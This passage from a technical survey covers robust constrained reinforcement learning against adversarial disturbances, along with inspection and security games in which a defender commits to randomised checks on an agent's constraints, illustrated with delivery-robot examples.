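The gap is under 2%, but no value of the multiplier $\lambda$ makes the 42% policy the best choice. When $\lambda$ is below about 2.45, the penalised score is highest for never requesting an inspection, which breaks the constraint. Above 2.45, it is highest for always requesting one, which is safe but guarantees a reward of only 1.455. This problem would not arise if the developer knew the failure rate exactly, because every step of inspection would then replace exactly one step of work and the trade-off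 would be a straight line. Ma and colleagues caution that a gap does not prove that multiplier-based training must miss the best policy.

The result also depends on which policies the agent may use. Suppose the agent could choose at random before each episode, with a 45% chance of always requesting inspections and a 55% chance of never requesting them. It would then meet the floor and guarantee 1.755, which closes the gap. *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality* (2024) does prove strong duality for problems with separate worst cases, and Ma and colleagues attribute the difference to its use of a different set of policies.

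Training can also get stuck when there is no gap. Kitamura and colleagues construct a problem with two possible environments, one worst for the task and the other worst for the constraint. At a certain poor policy, a small change that would help the task in the first environment would do as much harm to the constraint in the second. The two gradients used to update the policy then cancel out, and training stops. With a discount factor of 0.99, the resulting policy's penalised score is at least 18 worse than the best, on a scale where a cost of 1 at every step totals 100.

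Kitamura and colleagues proposed replacing the sum with a maximum, so that each training step targets only the task or only the constraint. They reported a proof that this always finds a near-optimal policy, but later withdrew the result in an erratum. According to the erratum, finding a near-optimal policy is NP-hard, even when the adversary's options in one situation do not depend on what it does in others. We should therefore not expect any method to be both fast and reliable on every problem of this kind. The guarantee for Ma and colleagues' algorithm, which also avoids adding the two objectives, allows an error proportional to how much the possible environments differ.

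### A penalty that gives no credit for extra safety

Ganguly and colleagues keep a single adversary but change what it minimises. Their "rectified" penalty applies only when safety falls below the floor:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\mu}\Big[V_r(\pi,\mu)-\lambda\max\big(0,\;b-V_u(\pi,\mu)\big)\Big].$$

The weight $\lambda$ is large and fixed. In the earlier robot example, with a floor of 0.5 and a weight of 10, option x leaves safety above the floor, so it incurs no penalty and scores 0. Option y leaves safety 0.5 below the floor, so the penalty is 5 and the score is $1-5=-4$. The adversary chooses y, and the agent will prefer any policy that always meets the floor, because such a policy can't score below zero.

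A weighted sum with a weight of 10 would also have led the adversary to y, since x would score 5 and y would score −4. The rectified penalty works better when the robot's policy is safe. Suppose the robot learns to slow down in crowds, so that y now leaves it with a safety of 0.6 and a reward of 1. The robot then meets the safety floor whatever the adversary does. Under the weighted sum, x scores $10\times0.5=5$ and y scores $1+10\times0.1=2$, so the adversary chooses y and the robot appears to guarantee a reward of 1, even though x, the van, would reduce its reward to 0. Under the rectified penalty, neither option incurs a penalty, so the adversary minimises reward and chooses the van.

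The adversary in effect looks for a violation first and attacks the reward if it can't find one. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a weight of 10, it might still ignore a violation with a shortfall of less than 0.1 and lower the reward instead. A smaller weight can make it ignore larger violations. With a weight of 1.5, option y against the original robot scores $1-0.75=0.25$, so the adversary chooses x and misses the violation.

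Ganguly and colleagues build this penalty into an algorithm called RHC-UCRL, for an agent that does not know how its surroundings will respond. After each episode, the agent fits a model to what it has seen and keeps every model still plausible. It chooses the policy with the best rectified score under the most favourable plausible model, assuming that the adversary acts in the way that lowers that score the most. The adversary then chooses its policy under the least favourable model. The two play an episode against each other, the new data rule out some models, and the process repeats.

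The guarantees concern two running totals over $T$ episodes. Write $\pi^*$ for the best safe policy, and $\pi_t$ and $\mu_t$ for the policies that the agent and adversary play in episode $t$. Regret is the guaranteed reward that the agent has given up by not using $\pi^*$, and violation is the total shortfall in safety:

$$R_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\min_\mu V_r(\pi^*,\mu)-\min_\mu V_r(\pi_t,\mu)\Big],\qquad
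\mathcal{V}_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max\big(0,\;b-V_u(\pi_t,\mu_t)\big).$$

Both totals grow more slowly than $T$, so the averages per episode tend to zero. This result requires smooth dynamics, a well-calibrated model and an environment that is not too hard to learn. $\mathcal{V}_T$ is stricter than a common measure that lets very safe episodes cancel out unsafe ones.

The violation guarantee is weaker in another respect, because regret compares worst cases while violation is measured only against $\mu_t$, the adversary used in training. Another adversary might have caused a larger violation in the same episode. Since $\mu_t$ minimises the rectified score rather than safety itself, the guarantee does not fully cover an attacker who cares only about breaking the constraint.

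A larger weight shrinks the part of the violation bound that comes from the penalty being finite, but it multiplies the regret bound. In the theory, the weight grows with the number of episodes $T$, as $T^a$ for some $a$ between 0 and ½. If we ignore slower-growing factors, $a=\tfrac14$ makes both bounds grow as $T^{3/4}$. Both bounds also contain a constant factor that grows exponentially with episode length. Even with a base of 1.1, an episode of 200 steps multiplies the bounds by about 190 million, so they are of little use for estimating how many episodes a real system would need.

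Ganguly and colleagues tested RHC-UCRL on two standard simulated tasks, with an adversary that disturbs the motion at every step. In CartPole, the agent balances a pole on a cart, and the cost is the cart's distance from the centre. RHC-UCRL reached a reward of nearly 500 after about 4,000 episodes and kept the cost below its limit of 30. RH-UCRL, an earlier algorithm that has an adversary but no constraint, earned slightly less reward and stayed above the limit from about episode 1,000. In Pendulum, where the agent holds a pendulum upright, RH-UCRL earned more reward than RHC-UCRL but exceeded the cost limit throughout the evaluation, while RHC-UCRL stayed within it.

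These results show that an adversary alone does not make an agent respect a constraint it has never been given. Ganguly and colleagues did not compare the rectified penalty with a weighted sum, so the results do not show whether it works better. They also set the penalty's weight by hand, at 30 for CartPole and 50 for Pendulum.

### Separate adversaries for safety and performance

Li and colleagues use two adversaries in what they call a constrained zero-sum Markov game. They also use a per-step limit, which requires the agent to keep $h(s)$, a measure of how safe each state is, at zero or above whatever the adversary does. For a car, $h$ could be the distance to a wall in metres. The safety value of a trip is the lowest $h$ it ever reaches. A trip on which $h$ is 5, 3, −1 and then 4 has a safety value of −1, even though it ends in a safe state.

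The safety value function $Q_h^*(s,a,d)$ extends this to choices. It is the lowest $h$ that will occur if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ while the adversary applies disturbance $d$, and from then on the agent acts as safely as it can and the adversary as dangerously as it can. The lowest point comes either now or later, so

$$Q_h^*(s,a,d)=\min\Big\{h(s),\;\max_{a'}\min_{d'}Q_h^*(s',a',d')\Big\},$$

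where $s'$ is the next state. Li and colleagues find the function by starting from a guess and applying a slightly discounted version of this equation until the values settle.

Suppose a car is moving at 4 metres per step. Its brakes reduce its speed by 2 at each step, but a disturbance can cancel half of the braking. Without the disturbance, the car covers 2 metres in the next step and then stops. Under the worst disturbance, it covers 3, 2 and 1 metres, or 6 in total, before it stops. If the wall is 5 metres away, the safety value is 3 without an adversary and −1 with one. At this speed, the robust invariant set (the safe set) begins 6 metres from the wall.

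Li and colleagues' scheme, dual policy iteration, trains a safety policy and a task policy together:

1. Compute the safety values of the current safety policy against the most dangerous disturbances.
2. Improve the safety policy by choosing, in each state, the action with the highest worst-case safety value.
3. Find the states that the safety policy can keep safe. In each of them, allow only those actions that keep the safety value at zero or above under every disturbance.
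4. In these states, improve the task policy so that it earns the most reward against the disturbances that reduce reward most, using only the allowed actions.
5. In all other states, have the task policy copy the safety policy.

The last step determines what the agent does once an adversary may be able to force a violation. The agent stops pursuing reward, tries to make the violation as small as possible, and heads back towards the safe set. If the number of states is finite and the dynamics are deterministic, both policies converge to the best possible ones, and the safe set found in step 3 never shrinks.

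For the first delivery robot, $h$ is safety minus 0.5. The safety adversary finds option y, where $h$ is −0.5, and the scheme rules out the behaviour that led to it. The performance adversary then attacks the remaining behaviour. Neither adversary has to weigh reward against safety, so the scheme avoids the problem with sums.

This does not solve the original problem, which has a limit on expected totals. That limit lets an agent incur some cost when the reward is high enough, whereas Li and colleagues' agent must avoid any action that some disturbance could make unsafe, however unlikely that disturbance is.

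For larger problems, Li and colleagues approximate the scheme with neural networks in the dually robust actor-critic (DRAC) algorithm. DRAC trains two adversary networks and, at each step, picks one at random to disturb the agent. It still uses Lagrange multipliers, with a separate one for each state, but it evaluates reward under the performance adversary and safety under the safety adversary before adding them. Outside the safe set, the multiplier rises to a preset maximum so that safety outweighs reward.

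Li and colleagues tested DRAC on a cart that must reach a target without tilting its pole by more than 0.2 radians, a racing car that must stay between two boundaries, and a two-legged walker that must keep its torso upright. The adversary could push the cart with up to half the agent's force and disturb the car with up to a quarter of the agent's range. They trained each method five times and tested it with no adversary, with a safety adversary and with a performance adversary.

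Of six methods, only DRAC and a simplified version trained without the performance adversary stayed safe in all nine combinations. A standard Lagrangian method stayed safe without an adversary but not under attack. The simplified version was as safe as DRAC even under performance attacks, but earned considerably less reward. This is good evidence that the two adversaries have different effects in training.

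One of the other methods came close to using a merged adversary. It trained the agent against a single opponent and added a bonus to the reward whenever the agent met the constraint. The resulting agent broke the constraint heavily, even when nobody attacked it. But so did an agent trained the same way without an opponent, so the bonus was probably a bigger problem than the merging.

The test adversaries came from DRAC's own training, so DRAC had already practised against them. An attacker trained from scratch against the finished agent might do better.

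The safety estimates also depend on examples of failure, which is a problem because a safer policy produces fewer violations, as Yang, Teh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration*. They prove that as violations become rarer, the error bound on the estimate of which states are safe grows. A worse estimate can then make the policy less safe. Training with a safety adversary may reduce this problem, because the adversary keeps pushing the agent towards violations.

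### Taking the smaller value instead of the sum

There is a way of combining reward and safety that lets one adversary represent both worst cases exactly, at least for a single decision. If the adversary minimises the smaller of the two numbers, then

$$\min_{\mu}\,\min\{f(\mu),g(\mu)\}=\min\Big\{\min_{\mu}f(\mu),\;\min_{\mu}g(\mu)\Big\}.$$

For the robot, the smaller number is 0 under both x and y, which matches the separate worst cases.

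Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, use this idea in a method for long sequences of decisions. A Bellman operator is a rule for updating the estimated value of a state from the values of the states that may follow it. Theirs caps the value of future reward at the safety value:

$$Q=(1-\gamma)\min\{r,g\}+\gamma\min\big\{\,r+\mathbb{E}[V(s')],\;Q_{\text{safe}}\big\}.$$

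Here $g$ plays the same role as Li and colleagues' $h$, $V(s')$ is the worst-case joint value of the next state, and $Q_{\text{safe}}$ is the safety value of the policy the agent is currently learning. If an action leads to a violation, $Q_{\text{safe}}$ is negative, and the joint value cannot exceed it, however large the future reward.

The method learns $Q_{\text{safe}}$ quickly and $Q$ more slowly, so the safety estimate can keep up with the changing policy. The exact equality above does not fully carry over to many steps, because $Q_{\text{safe}}$ assumes the adversary will keep minimising the joint value rather than safety alone. To prove that the agent stays safe against every disturbance, Rao and colleagues must assume that each unsafe action gets a clearly negative safety estimate under at least one disturbance.

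The cap can also cut off reward that the agent could earn safely. To prevent this, Rao and colleagues multiply the safety measure by a large number $K$. Their proof that the agent earns the most reward possible within the safe set requires

$$K\ge\frac{(2-\gamma)R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)\,\delta},$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward in one step and $\delta$ is the smallest safety value that any of the safe policies under consideration reaches. With $\gamma=0.99$, $R_{\max}=1$ and $\delta=0.1$, $K$ must be at least 1,010. It grows without limit as safe policies come closer to the boundary, which is a drawback because the best policy often runs right along it.

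Rao and colleagues measured the effect of $K$ on a simple moving object with 60,379 possible states and no adversary, where they could compute the best safe policy exactly. Their method matched that policy with $K=20{,}000$, but fell short by an average of 0.54 with $K=10{,}000$ and 5.6 with $K=1{,}000$. A simpler approach, which learns reward and safety separately and then forbids the unsafe actions, fell short by 0.30. None of the methods caused a violation.

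They then trained a neural-network version, JointSAC, on 11 simulated tasks in which an adversary pushes on the agent's body. They compared it with methods including PPO-Lagrangian and SAC-Lagrangian, each trained with the single merged adversary from the start of the section, which minimises the penalised sum of reward and safety. They also compared it with a safety filter, which lets an ordinary agent act freely and overrides it when an action looks unsafe. The table gives the average reward and cost over 1,500 test episodes for five of the tasks.

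| Task | JointSAC (reward / cost) | Safety filter | PPO-Lagrangian | SAC-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,267 / 0.03 | 1,170 / 0 | 1,074 / 0.97 | 755 / 0.40 |
| Walker | 2,870 / 0 | 973 / 0 | 3,963 / 0.25 | 701 / 0.27 |
| Inverted pendulum | 999 / 0 | 1,000 / 0 | 506 / 0.60 | 1,000 / 0 |
| Half-cheetah with speed limit (v0) | 1,783 / 0 | 986 / 0.01 | 2,214 / 153 | 2,256 / 0.15 |
| Walker with speed limit (v1) | 2,057 / 0.02 | 576 / 0.21 | 1,178 / 1.52 | 433 / 0.60 |

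In the first three tasks a violation ends the episode, so the cost is roughly the share of episodes that end in failure. JointSAC's average cost was at most 0.03 in all 11 tasks. The methods with a merged adversary were much less consistent. SAC-Lagrangian did perfectly on the pendulum but failed in about 40% of episodes with the hopper. Judging by the spread between runs, PPO-Lagrangian's cost of 153 comes almost entirely from one of its five training runs, so merging the adversaries can work in most runs and still fail badly in one.

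The merged adversary may not be the main reason for these differences. JointSAC also learns a safety value for every state, whereas the Lagrangian methods control an expected total. Rao and colleagues tuned $K$ for each task, choosing the largest value that caused neither violations nor unstable training. The chosen values, between 200 and 1,200, are not guaranteed to satisfy the condition in their proof, and the proof's strict safety guarantee does not hold with neural networks anyway. They also limited the adversary's strength in each task, because every method, including JointSAC, had many violations when the adversary pushed harder.

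## What does a defender gain by committing first?

A defender can train an agent to resist attacks, and can also check for violations and punish whoever causes them. Checks cost money, so the defender usually has to choose what to check and how often. This is an inspection game, in which one side would gain by breaking a rule undetected and the other cannot inspect all the time. Game theorists began to study this problem in the 1960s for arms control, and *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys later applications in auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance.

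Suppose a company leases delivery robots to couriers. Each robot has a speed limiter, and a courier who disables it can deliver more parcels, so this is a constraint attack that raises the robot's reward. The courier gains 1 from tampering if the company does not inspect the robot, and loses $d$ if it does, perhaps through a fine or the end of the contract. Complying earns the courier nothing extra. If the company inspects with probability $p$, the courier's expected gain from tampering is

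$$(1-p) - p\,d = 1-(1+d)\,p .$$

This is negative when $p$ is above $1/(1+d)$, so the courier then does best by complying. If $d$ is 9, the company has to inspect just over 10% of the time. If $d$ is 1, it has to inspect more than half the time, and if $d$ is 0, no rate below 100% is enough.

Inspectors can also miss tampering. If an inspection finds it with probability $\lambda$, which *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) calls the efficiency of inspection, the threshold rises to $1/(\lambda(1+d))$. With $d=9$ and $\lambda=0.5$, the company has to inspect 20% of the time. With the same $d$ and $\lambda$ below 0.1, the courier would still gain by tampering even if the company inspected every robot every day.

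### Announcing the inspection rate

Kroer (2022), in *Stackelberg equilibrium and Security Games*, gives an example that we can apply to the couriers. The company's payoff comes first in each cell, and $d$ is 9.

| | Courier tampers | Courier complies |
|---|---|---|
| Company inspects | −6, −9 | −1, 0 |
| Company does not inspect | −10, 1 | 0, 0 |

An inspection costs the company 1, and tampering hurts it badly even if it finds out.

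Suppose first that both sides choose at the same time. If the courier always complied, the company would save money by never inspecting, and the courier would then start to tamper. The only Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies from which neither side gains by changing its own) is for the company to inspect 10% of the time and the courier to tamper 20% of the time. The company's expected payoff is then −2.

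A harsher penalty does not help the company here. If $d$ were 99, the company would inspect only 1% of the time, but the courier would still tamper 20% of the time and the company would still get −2. The courier's rate stays at 20% because that is where inspecting and not inspecting are equally good for the company, which depends on the company's payoffs and not on the penalty.

Now suppose the company announces that it will inspect 10% of the time, or very slightly more, and sticks to it. The courier complies, and the company pays only for its inspections, so its expected payoff is −0.1. The inspection rate is the same as before, but the company's loss is 20 times smaller. A harsher penalty now helps too, and with $d=99$ the loss falls to 0.01.

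This is inspector leadership, which Maschler (1966) proposed in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game* for cases where one side has already promised to obey. The inspector can announce a randomised strategy, but the other side can't openly threaten to break its promise. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) shows that leadership helps when the inspector prefers compliance to violation at the threshold rate. The company easily meets this condition, since its payoff at a 10% inspection rate is −0.1 if the courier complies and −9.6 if the courier tampers. The courier's expected payoff is zero with or without the announcement, so the company gains without making the courier worse off. *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) extends the approach to inspections that can raise false alarms.

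The announcement has to bind the company. Once the courier complies, each inspection wastes money, so a courier who expects the company to cancel them will tamper. Von Stengel describes an inspector who uses a roulette wheel or similar device so that others can verify the probability. Conitzer (2016) explains in *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* that a defender who acts every day can also build a reputation, because an attacker can watch for weeks before acting. This only works for measures the attacker can observe.

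### When the attacker can count the inspections

A fixed number of inspections makes deterrence harder. In von Stengel's model, the inspector has a limited number to spread over several periods, and the other side sees each one happen. Suppose the company has one inspection for two days. If it inspects on day one, the courier can tamper freely on day two. If it doesn't, it will certainly inspect on day two, and the courier will comply then.

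Let $p$ be the probability that the company inspects on day one. Tampering that day is worth $1-10p$ to the courier, as before. Complying is now worth $p$, the chance of a free violation on day two. The two are equal when $p=1/11$, so the company commits to that rate, and the courier complies on day one and waits for day two. The expected number of violations is 1/11. If the company loses 1 from an undetected violation and 0.5 from a detected one, its expected loss is also 1/11, compared with 2/3 without the commitment.

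The company would do better to draw separately each day, with a probability of inspecting just above 10%. The courier would then never know that the inspections had run out, and would comply on both days. This would take only about 0.2 inspections on average, though about 1% of the time the company would need two. Von Stengel suggests a similar change to the model, in which a treaty fixes the overall frequency of inspections instead of their number.

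In von Stengel's model, the inspector does not need to know whether violations have already happened. The best inspection rate depends only on how many periods and inspections remain, provided that the penalty for each violation is proportional to what the violator would have gained from it. This is useful against constraint attacks because a defender may not know how many it has missed.

### Finding the best commitment

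A strong Stackelberg equilibrium extends inspector leadership to any game with a leader and a follower. The leader commits to the mixed strategy that gives it the highest expected payoff, assuming the follower will choose a best response and break ties in the leader's favour. In the courier game, the company inspects exactly 10% of the time, and the courier, who is indifferent at that rate, complies.

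Without the assumption about ties, the company would have no best strategy, because for any rate above 10%, a slightly lower one would also work and be cheaper. The assumption is less generous than it may look, since the leader can usually remove the tie by changing its strategy a little, though this leaves almost no room for error.

Being able to commit never hurts a leader who can randomise. The leader could always commit to its strategy from a Nash equilibrium, and the follower would then either respond as in that equilibrium or choose a response at least as good for the leader. Committing can hurt a leader who must commit to a single action. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, such a leader would always lose.

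Korzhyk et al. and Conitzer use the same small game to show how commitment can change the leader's own strategy. The leader chooses a row, and its payoff is listed first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If both players move at the same time, the leader plays Up, which earns 1 more than Down whatever the follower does. The follower expects this and plays Left, so the leader gets 1. If the leader can commit to Down, it gives up the extra 1 from playing Up, but the follower then plays Right and the leader gets 2.

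The leader does better still by committing to a mixture. If the leader plays Up 49% of the time and Down 51%, the follower still slightly prefers Right, and the leader gets $0.49\times3+0.51\times2=2.49$. At 50% each, the follower is indifferent and breaks the tie in the leader's favour, so the leader gets 2.5.

Conitzer and Sandholm published a general method for finding the best mixture in 2006. For each action of the follower, the method finds the leader's best mixture among those that make this action a best response. Let $x$ be the probability of Up:

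- To make the follower play Left, the leader needs $x \ge 1-x$. Its payoff is then $x$, which is highest at $x=1$, for a payoff of 1.
- To make the follower play Right, it needs $1-x \ge x$. Its payoff is then $3x+2(1-x)=2+x$, which is highest at $x=0.5$, for a payoff of 2.5.

The leader chooses the better of the two. Each step is a linear program, meaning it maximises a linear function subject to linear inequalities, which computers can do quickly. Conitzer and Korzhyk, in *Commitment to Correlated Strategies*, show how to merge the separate programs into one. Computing a Nash equilibrium of a general-sum game is much harder, and computer scientists generally consider it intractable.

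The method needs a list of everything the leader could do. This is practical for inspections, but an agent with two possible actions in each of 100 states has about $10^{30}$ deterministic policies. The method is therefore much easier to use for scheduling checks on an agent than for choosing the agent's whole policy.

### Constraints as targets

In a security game, the defender has several targets and too few resources to protect them all. The attacker chooses one target, and both sides' payoffs depend only on which target it is and whether the defender was protecting it. Protection always helps the defender and hurts the attacker. A target's coverage is the probability that the defender is protecting it.

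We can treat each of an agent's constraints as a target. Suppose a delivery robot must keep its distance from people, obey a speed limit and stay out of a private yard. An attacker gains 6 by making it get too close to someone, 3 by making it speed and 2 by making it enter the yard. The company can check one constraint on each trip, and a check always stops a violation of that constraint, so the attacker gains nothing. If a constraint is worth $v_i$ to the attacker and is checked with probability $c_i$, called its coverage, attacking it yields $(1-c_i)v_i$ on average.

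| Coverage (distance, speed, yard) | Distance | Speed | Yard | Attacker's best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal: 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 4 | 2 | 1.33 | 4 |
| Distance only: 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Proportional to value: 6/11, 3/11, 2/11 | 2.73 | 2.18 | 1.64 | 2.73 |
| Best: 2/3, 1/3, 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

To find the best coverage, suppose the company wants to hold the attacker to some amount $E$. It then needs $c_i = 1-E/v_i$ for every constraint worth more than $E$, and no coverage for the others. The lowest $E$ it can afford is the one at which the coverage adds up to one full check:

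$$\left(1-\frac{E}{6}\right)+\left(1-\frac{E}{3}\right)=1, \quad\text{so}\quad E=2 .$$

The yard needs no coverage because it is worth only 2 even when nobody checks it. The company can carry out this plan by rolling a die before each trip, checking distance on a roll of 1 to 4 and speed on a 5 or 6.

This calculation does not include the company's own losses. Korzhyk and colleagues prove that if each check can cover any single target, the defender's best commitment always minimises the attacker's best result. They also prove that the same coverage is a Nash equilibrium strategy when both sides move at once. The company therefore does not need to know whether the attacker has been watching.

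Committing can still help by changing which constraint the attacker chooses. Suppose the company loses 10 from a distance violation, 2 from a speed violation and 5 from a yard violation. With the best coverage, its expected loss is 3.33 if the attacker chooses distance, 1.33 for speed and 5 for the yard. A company that commits can move a tiny amount of coverage away from speed. The attacker then prefers to attack speed, and the company's expected loss is about 1.33. If both sides move at once, the company's expected loss is between 1.67 and 2.5, because the attacker must sometimes attack distance too. If it attacked only speed, the company would use all its checks there.

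A security game with 100 constraints and ten checks has about 17 trillion possible assignments of checks, too many for the general method. Kroer describes a linear program that works directly with the coverage probabilities, so this game needs only 100 numbers if the checks are interchangeable. When each check covers one constraint, a computer can always turn the probabilities back into a lottery over actual assignments. When each check covers a fixed group of constraints, the problem is NP-hard in general.

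Security agencies have used these models since 2007. Besides the ARMOR system at Los Angeles airport, the US Federal Air Marshals Service has used a system called IRIS to assign marshals to flights, with each marshal flying a tour that must end where it began. Conitzer also lists port patrols, fare inspections and patrols against poachers. These deployments show that agencies can compute random schedules and carry them out, but they don't by themselves show that the schedules prevented attacks. Prevention would be hard to measure for airports and flights because attacks are rare and an attacker who gives up leaves no record. Korzhyk and colleagues' experiments measured how often the best commitment is also an equilibrium strategy in the games they tested, not whether schedules prevent attacks.

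### Attackers with nothing to lose

In the example with three constraints, the attacker always attacks, because it loses nothing when an attempt fails. Suppose instead that it loses $f$. To deter attacks on a constraint worth $v_i$, the company needs coverage of at least $v_i/(v_i+f)$. If $f$ is 7, that is 46% for distance, 30% for speed and 22% for the yard, or 98% in total, so one check per trip is just enough to deter every attack. The yard now needs coverage too, because the company is trying to make every attack worse than doing nothing. If $f$ is 0, the company would need to check all three constraints on every trip.

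A real attacker has something to lose only if the defender can identify and reach them. In an inspection game, the violator bears the penalty, but in a constraint attack, someone else makes the agent break the rule. Taking the robot out of service punishes the company, and might be what a competitor wants.

An attacker who loses nothing can also keep trying. With coverage of 2/3, each attempt on the distance rule succeeds a third of the time, so the attacker needs three attempts on average and has a 98% chance of succeeding within ten. In von Stengel's model, the attacker can't keep trying after being detected, because the game ends at the first detection. This reflects the much closer surveillance that an identified violator may face.

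In *Inspection Games over Time*, Avenhaus and Krieger (2020) show how the penalty needed to deter a violation depends on the quality of inspection. In their example, inspectors visit a nuclear storage site at one of three quarterly opportunities, without revealing which, and check everything at the end of the year. An operator who diverts material gains steadily until the inspectors find out. With the best random schedule, this takes five and a half months on average, so the penalty must exceed what the operator would gain in that time. If the quarterly inspection misses half of all violations, the penalty must exceed eight months' gain. Avenhaus and Krieger warn that in many applications one can estimate these gains and losses only very roughly, if at all.

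A defender can also give the attacker something to lose by paying for good behaviour. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2024), in *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers*, study leaders who commit to payments as well as to a strategy. In one example, the leader cannot get a positive payoff from either kind of commitment alone, but gets 1/3 from both together. In the courier game, a payment of $w$ for complying lowers the threshold to $(1-w)/(1+d)$. If the courier has nothing else to lose, a payment of 0.5 reduces the necessary inspection rate from 100% to 50%. For an outside attacker, the payment could be a reward for reporting a weakness instead of using it. The defender's costs would include payments to people who would never have attacked.

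### Checks that do not stop the violation

Coverage has to be measured as the probability that a check stops the attack, which may be lower than the probability that a check takes place. Suppose the robot's checks work only half the time. The coverage that was best before, with 2/3 on distance and 1/3 on speed, now gives the attacker an expected gain of 4, which is as bad for the company as splitting perfect checks equally. The company should instead check distance on every trip, which limits the attacker's expected gain to 3.

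A monitor's average success rate can also be misleading. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of violations in testing but always misses the same 10%. An attacker who finds one of those can repeat it and never be caught. The defender could treat each method of attack as a separate target, but would then need to know all the methods. The defender could instead choose between two different monitors at random, with equal probability. If no violation escapes both, this gives at least a 50% chance of catching any attack, as long as the attacker can't see which monitor is running.

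Partial coverage may also leave the agent over its cost limit. In the earlier shortcut example, the limit was 0.1, and an attack raised the robot's expected cost from 0.1 to 0.5. If the company stops two thirds of these attacks and the attacker tries on every trip, the expected cost is about 0.23, still more than twice the limit. Even if the robot had no cost without an attack, and the attack still added 0.4, the company would have to stop 75% of attacks to stay within the limit. Besides stopping some attacks, the company therefore has to deter the attacker or leave the robot a margin below the limit.

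### Attacks on several constraints at once

A single action can break more than one constraint, as when a robot speeds through a crowd in the private yard. How this affects the defender depends on what a check does. Suppose a check prevents only the violation it looks for, such as by capping the robot's speed but letting it stay in the yard. With coverage of 2/3, 1/3 and 0, an attack on all three constraints yields $2+2+2=6$, three times as much as an attack on one. The company does best by checking distance on every trip, which still leaves the attacker with 5.

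If a failed check stops the robot completely, the same attack always fails, because the company checks either distance or speed on every trip and this action breaks both constraints. The attacker would do better to break one constraint at a time, for an expected payoff of 2. A defender who expects combined attacks therefore has good reason to make any failed check stop the whole action.

When one check covers several constraints, wasting some protection can also be worthwhile. In one of Korzhyk and colleagues' examples, a single patrol can protect either targets A and B together or two other targets that the attacker never wants. The defender would much rather the attacker chose A, but the attacker prefers B if the patrol always protects A and B. The defender does best by committing to send the patrol to the unwanted targets half the time, which makes A attractive enough for the attacker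 to choose it. The defender's payoff is then 9.5, compared with −2 when both sides move at once.

Korzhyk and colleagues also consider an attacker who can hit two targets at once. In one example, an attack on the most sensitive target costs the defender 11 without protection and 10 with it. Two other targets cost 3 each without protection and nothing with it. If both sides move at the same time, the defender leaves the sensitive target unprotected, because protection there saves only 1. The attacker hits it every time, and the defender loses 12.5 on average. A defender who commits first instead protects the sensitive target with probability 2/3 and each of the others with probability 1/6. The attacker then hits the other two, and the defender's average loss falls to 5.

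Protecting the sensitive target helps the defender only because the attacker sees the protection and goes elsewhere. Against an attacker who isn't watching, the same checks would do more good on the other two targets. Korzhyk and colleagues found this conflict between the best strategies for the two cases in a relatively large number of games with several simultaneous attacks, so a defender in this position needs to know whether the attacker can observe its strategy.

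## Which commitments hold up when the attacker does not respond as predicted?

The commitment from the last section is best against an attacker who sees the defender's coverage exactly, chooses a best response, and breaks ties in the defender's favour. Real attackers may do none of these things, even if the defender knows exactly what they want.

A small game from Korzhyk and colleagues shows how much a commitment's payoff can depend on whether the attacker responds as predicted. Applied to the delivery robot, the attacker gains 1 from breaking any of three constraints if the company isn't checking it, and nothing if the company is. The company can check one constraint per trip. It gains 1 from catching the attacker on distance, 2 on speed and 3 on the yard, and nothing if it misses. The table gives the company's expected payoff for three ways of dividing its checks.

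| Coverage (distance, speed, yard) | Attack on distance | Attack on speed | Attack on yard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal: 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Adjusted: 0.35, 0.35, 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Worst-case: 6/11, 3/11, 2/11 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

Equal coverage is the best commitment. It holds the attacker to 2/3, the lowest possible, and an attacker who breaks ties in the company's favour then chooses the yard, so the company gets 1. The worst-case commitment, in the last row, guarantees the company 6/11 whatever the attacker does, while equal coverage guarantees only 1/3.

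### When the attacker cannot see the commitment

If the attacker has not been watching, in the Nash equilibrium it attacks distance 6/11 of the time, speed 3/11 and the yard 2/11. This makes a check on each constraint equally valuable, so the company still can't do better than equal coverage, but its expected payoff falls from 1 to 6/11.

The last section covered the case where each check can protect any single target. Korzhyk and colleagues prove more generally that, against an attacker who hits one target, the best commitment is always a Nash strategy if a check that can cover a group of targets can also cover any part of that group. To see why, suppose the best commitment left the attacker with more than the lowest possible payoff. The defender could start from the coverage that achieves the lowest payoff and trim it until the attacker had the same favourite targets as before, but with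 each of them better protected. The defender would then do better, so the original commitment wasn't the best. The proof needs the condition on groups because trimming requires the defender to leave out individual targets.

They also prove that the Nash equilibria of these games are interchangeable. If there are several, the defender can play its strategy from any of them, regardless of which one the attacker chooses.

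Air marshals don't naturally meet the condition, because they fly complete tours. A marshal could travel one leg as an ordinary passenger, but the attacker would have to believe the marshal would not intervene in a hijacking. Software checks may meet it more easily, since a developer can usually switch off part of a check.

The condition is sufficient but often unnecessary. Korzhyk and colleagues generated 1,000 random games with ten targets for each of many settings. When each check had to cover a fixed group of two or three targets and the attacker hit one target, the best commitment was not a Nash strategy in fewer than 6% of games. This never happened when the defender had many groups to choose from.

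As the last section showed, the result often fails when the attacker can hit several targets, because some coverage works only if the attacker sees it. Another of Korzhyk and colleagues' examples, with one check and two simultaneous attacks, shows what a defender risks by committing anyway:

- The attacker always hits target A, which costs the defender 2 without protection and nothing with it.
- Target B costs 10 without protection and 9 with it.
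- Target C costs 1 without protection and nothing with it. The attacker prefers B to C unless the defender protects B at least half the time.

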